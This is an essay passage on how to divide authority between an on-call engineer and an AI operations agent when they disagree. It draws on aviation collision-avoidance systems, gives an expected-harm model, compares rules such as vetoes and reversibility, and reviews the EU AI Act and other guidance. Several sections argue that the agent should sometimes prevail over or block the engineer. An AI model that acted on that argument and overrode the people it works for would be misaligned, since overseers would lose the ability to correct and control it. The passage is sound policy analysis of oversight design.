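In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory says flying into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 deaths and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Israel is now fitting the system to its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install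 Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

These figures come from the system's developers and don't show how often it has pulled up needlessly. But the reported saves are fairly convincing, since an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive.

Much of the system's success probably comes from how little it intervenes. According to FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, avoiding the ground is the lowest of the system's three main priorities. The system does nothing unless it can establish both that the danger is real and that acting would make the flight safer. Frequent false alarms could distract pilots or lead them to switch it off. The pilot therefore prevails in most disagreements about how to fly, because the system doesn't intervene.

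### Testing the premises

The first premise, that a human is responsible, is true, but the responsible human may not be the one on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the company that ran the Zurich control centre and cleared four other employees. If an agent makes an outage worse, the person most responsible may be whoever set its permissions months earlier. That person may be asleep during the outage, when somebody has to decide immediately. This is a good reason to have a person on call, but it doesn't show that the person on call should win every dispute with the agent.

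The second premise is that authority should follow responsibility. It is reasonable to match the two, but a rule can also do this by moving responsibility to fit authority. Under the European rule, when a pilot follows an advisory and departs from the controller's instruction, the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they are back on their assigned path, or that they are returning to it and have accepted a new one.

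Moving responsibility is harder with an AI agent, because the agent can't take on what the engineer gives up. The pilot's responsibility is also less clear than the controller's, because CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot responsible for whatever action will best avoid a collision, although the other rule largely dictates that action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) warns that giving operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. A company could reduce the problem by naming the person who approved each case in which software may overrule the engineer. That person would be responsible for the rule, and the engineer only for following it.

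The third premise, that the human can intervene in time, fails for an unconscious pilot and for an engineer who is still in bed. Even alert drivers can need half a minute or more to regain steady control. But these delays mainly justify letting the machine act first. An engineer who is at the keyboard and objecting is evidently able to intervene in time.

Auto GCAS shows why this reply isn't always enough. A pilot's push could come soon enough to spoil the recovery but too late to replace it with a better one. The same could happen if an engineer stopped an agent after it had switched six of ten servers to a new database. Who prevails should depend on whether the person has time to carry out an alternative, not just to interrupt.

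The evidence on the fourth premise, about judgement, is mixed. The controller at Überlingen didn't know that the Boeing was descending, but the 737 MAX pilots were right to resist software acting on a false sensor reading. Whether the person or the agent judges better depends on the kind of decision and the information each has.

### Who is right when they disagree

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and the agent and the engineer judge independently. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right and *q* the chance that the engineer is. Let *A* be the harm if the agent prevails when it is wrong, and *E* the harm if the engineer prevails when the engineer is wrong. When they disagree, letting the agent prevail does less expected harm if

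p(1 − q)E > q(1 − p)A.

If the agent is right 95% of the time and the engineer 80%, they disagree in 23% of cases, and the agent is right in about 83% of those. On these figures, the agent should prevail unless its mistakes are at least 4.75 times as harmful as the engineer's. That might be true of a failover that could lose customers' orders, but probably not of restarting one server.

The result depends on the kind of fault. If the outage is unusual and the agent's chance of being right falls to 60%, the engineer is right in about 73% of disagreements. An agent that is better on average can therefore be the wrong one to trust in the incidents people argue about most. The engineer will often not know whether an incident is unusual until afterwards.

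The model also leaves out discussion between the engineer and the agent. An engineer who hears the agent's reason may change their mind, and a good reason is more useful than any average. There was no time for this at Überlingen, but most outages allow a minute for it.

A stronger defence of human authority does not rely on the fourth premise. Even if people are worse judges in ordinary cases, a reliable way to overrule the agent limits the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. The agent's past accuracy is a poor guide to such failures. For example, an attacker may have tampered with what the agent reads, or a mistaken instruction may have made every copy of the agent wrong at once. This is a good argument for always having an off switch, but a much weaker one for letting every casual command from a person override the agent. The paddle switch in the F-16 provides an off switch without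 giving every casual command that power.

### Alternative rules

One alternative lets the agent prevail in a short list of cases agreed in advance. Another lets either party stop an action but only one of them start it. Under a third, the engineer prevails if the action is easy to undo, and otherwise both parties or a second person must agree. The table applies these rules to three disagreements, assuming that the engineer has control.

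| Disagreement | Human always prevails | Machine prevails in listed cases | Either may stop | Reversibility decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer wants to restart one of ten servers and the agent objects | Restart | Restart | No restart | Restart |
| The engineer wants a failover that would lose recent orders and the agent objects | Failover | No failover, if listed | No failover | Wait for a second person |
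| The agent is halfway through switching servers to another database and the engineer says stop | Stop | Finish switching, if listed | Stop | Depends on whether a half-finished switch can be undone |

A list works well when the danger is easy to define and measure, as with two aircraft on a collision course. Most outages are less clear, and someone has to foresee each case to list it. A wrong entry could also be dangerous, because the software would enforce it even against an engineer who had noticed the mistake. The list should therefore be short, and the engineer should be able to override a block through a separate, deliberate step that alerts a colleague.

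It also matters which machine prevails. TCAS and Auto GCAS are fixed programs that engineers have tested for one purpose, whereas an AI agent's behaviour is harder to predict. On a web service, the gateway checks plain conditions, so it is a better candidate than the agent to overrule a person. The agent could still object to anything, but its objections would not be binding.

Letting either party stop an action is attractive because mistaken actions often do more harm than short delays. It also gives the agent a veto without letting it do anything new. But the more steps a task has, the more likely it is to be wrongly stopped. If an agent wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently, a ten-step repair has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful stop. Each veto should therefore come with a reason and expire after a minute or two unless a person upholds it.

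Stopping is also not always safe. If two aircraft are heading towards each other at the same height, doing nothing is the most dangerous choice. Stopping halfway through a switch between databases might leave some orders in one and some in the other. For long operations, the company should decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop, and an agent told to stop should go to the nearest of those points. For the rule to work, somebody must also be able to start things when the engineer is absent, so the agent would have to hold that right until the engineer takes control.

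Letting reversibility determine who prevails fits the intuition that people should have more say over decisions with lasting effects. Sharma and Pursiainen propose a similar approach for power grids and other critical infrastructure, based on speed and consequences.

| Kind of task | Person's role |
|---|---|
| Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds | None during operation, within preset safety limits |
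| Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Watches and can override |
| Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Must approve before the system acts |
| An unexpected crisis | Sets the goals, limits and rules |

Restoring a service is an on-call engineer's job, so the scheme would require a person to approve every repair, including ones that Google and Microsoft already leave to agents. It draws on earlier research and standards but hasn't been tested. Requiring approval for every restart seems excessive for a small web service. It makes more sense for an electricity network, where restoring power by mistake can injure people.

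The weakness of a reversibility rule is that waiting can do irreversible harm too. Customers who leave during an outage may not come back, and a patient can't recover the hour when a hospital's records were unavailable. The rule must specify who decides if the second person doesn't answer within a few minutes. The engineer seems the best choice, since the engineer can at least explain the decision later and the agent's objection will be on record.

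For the 2 a.m. service, using several rules together would probably work better than any single rule. The engineer would prevail by default, the gateway would block a few combinations known to be unsafe, and an irreversible action would need a second person if one could be reached quickly.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement for human control. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

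Article 14 gives people the means to prevail but doesn't require that they prevail in every dispute. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, and oversight can include built-in limits that the system can't override. Article 14 also doesn't specify who has control while nobody is intervening, or whose command takes effect if a person and the system act at the same time.

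The duty also doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, it won't cover many on-call agents, because the systems they work on, such as an ordinary online shop, aren't critical infrastructure.

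EASA's guidance on machine learning makes a more useful distinction for an engineer and an agent, between human–AI cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a person achieve the person's own goal, using a division of tasks set in advance. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can change the division of tasks as they go, so they must communicate and share an understanding of the situation. The person keeps full authority in cooperation but only partial authority in collaboration.

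Most questions of control are therefore settled before cooperative work begins, while collaboration leaves them to the parties, so the handoffs and announcements described earlier matter much more. An engineer and an agent changing the same web service are closer to collaboration, though often without the communication that EASA's definition calls for.

The International Maritime Organization has developed an initially voluntary code for autonomous ships. The committees working on it agreed that every such ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, which would have been a sensible rule for the two sailors on the McCain's bridge. The rule establishes which person is in charge at a given moment, but not whether that person or the ship's automation is steering.

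In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and water plants. The agencies tell operators to keep people involved in important decisions, to build in ways for the AI to fail safely, and to treat people as responsible for safety. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and lets each operator decide how to divide control at any moment.

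| Text | Legal force | Does it settle who holds control at a given moment? |
|---|---|---|
| European rule on collision advisories | Binding | Yes, during an advisory |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but not yet applicable | No |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Guidance | Largely for cooperation, not for collaboration |
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary at first | Between people, but not between a person and the automation |
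| 2025 guidance on industrial control systems | Voluntary | No |

The collision rule is the most precise because it covers a single situation. It specifies the event that changes the usual order of authority, what the pilot must do, what the controller must not do, and how normal authority returns. A company could write its database rule in the same form, and add that the engineer isn't responsible for the effects of a refused restart.
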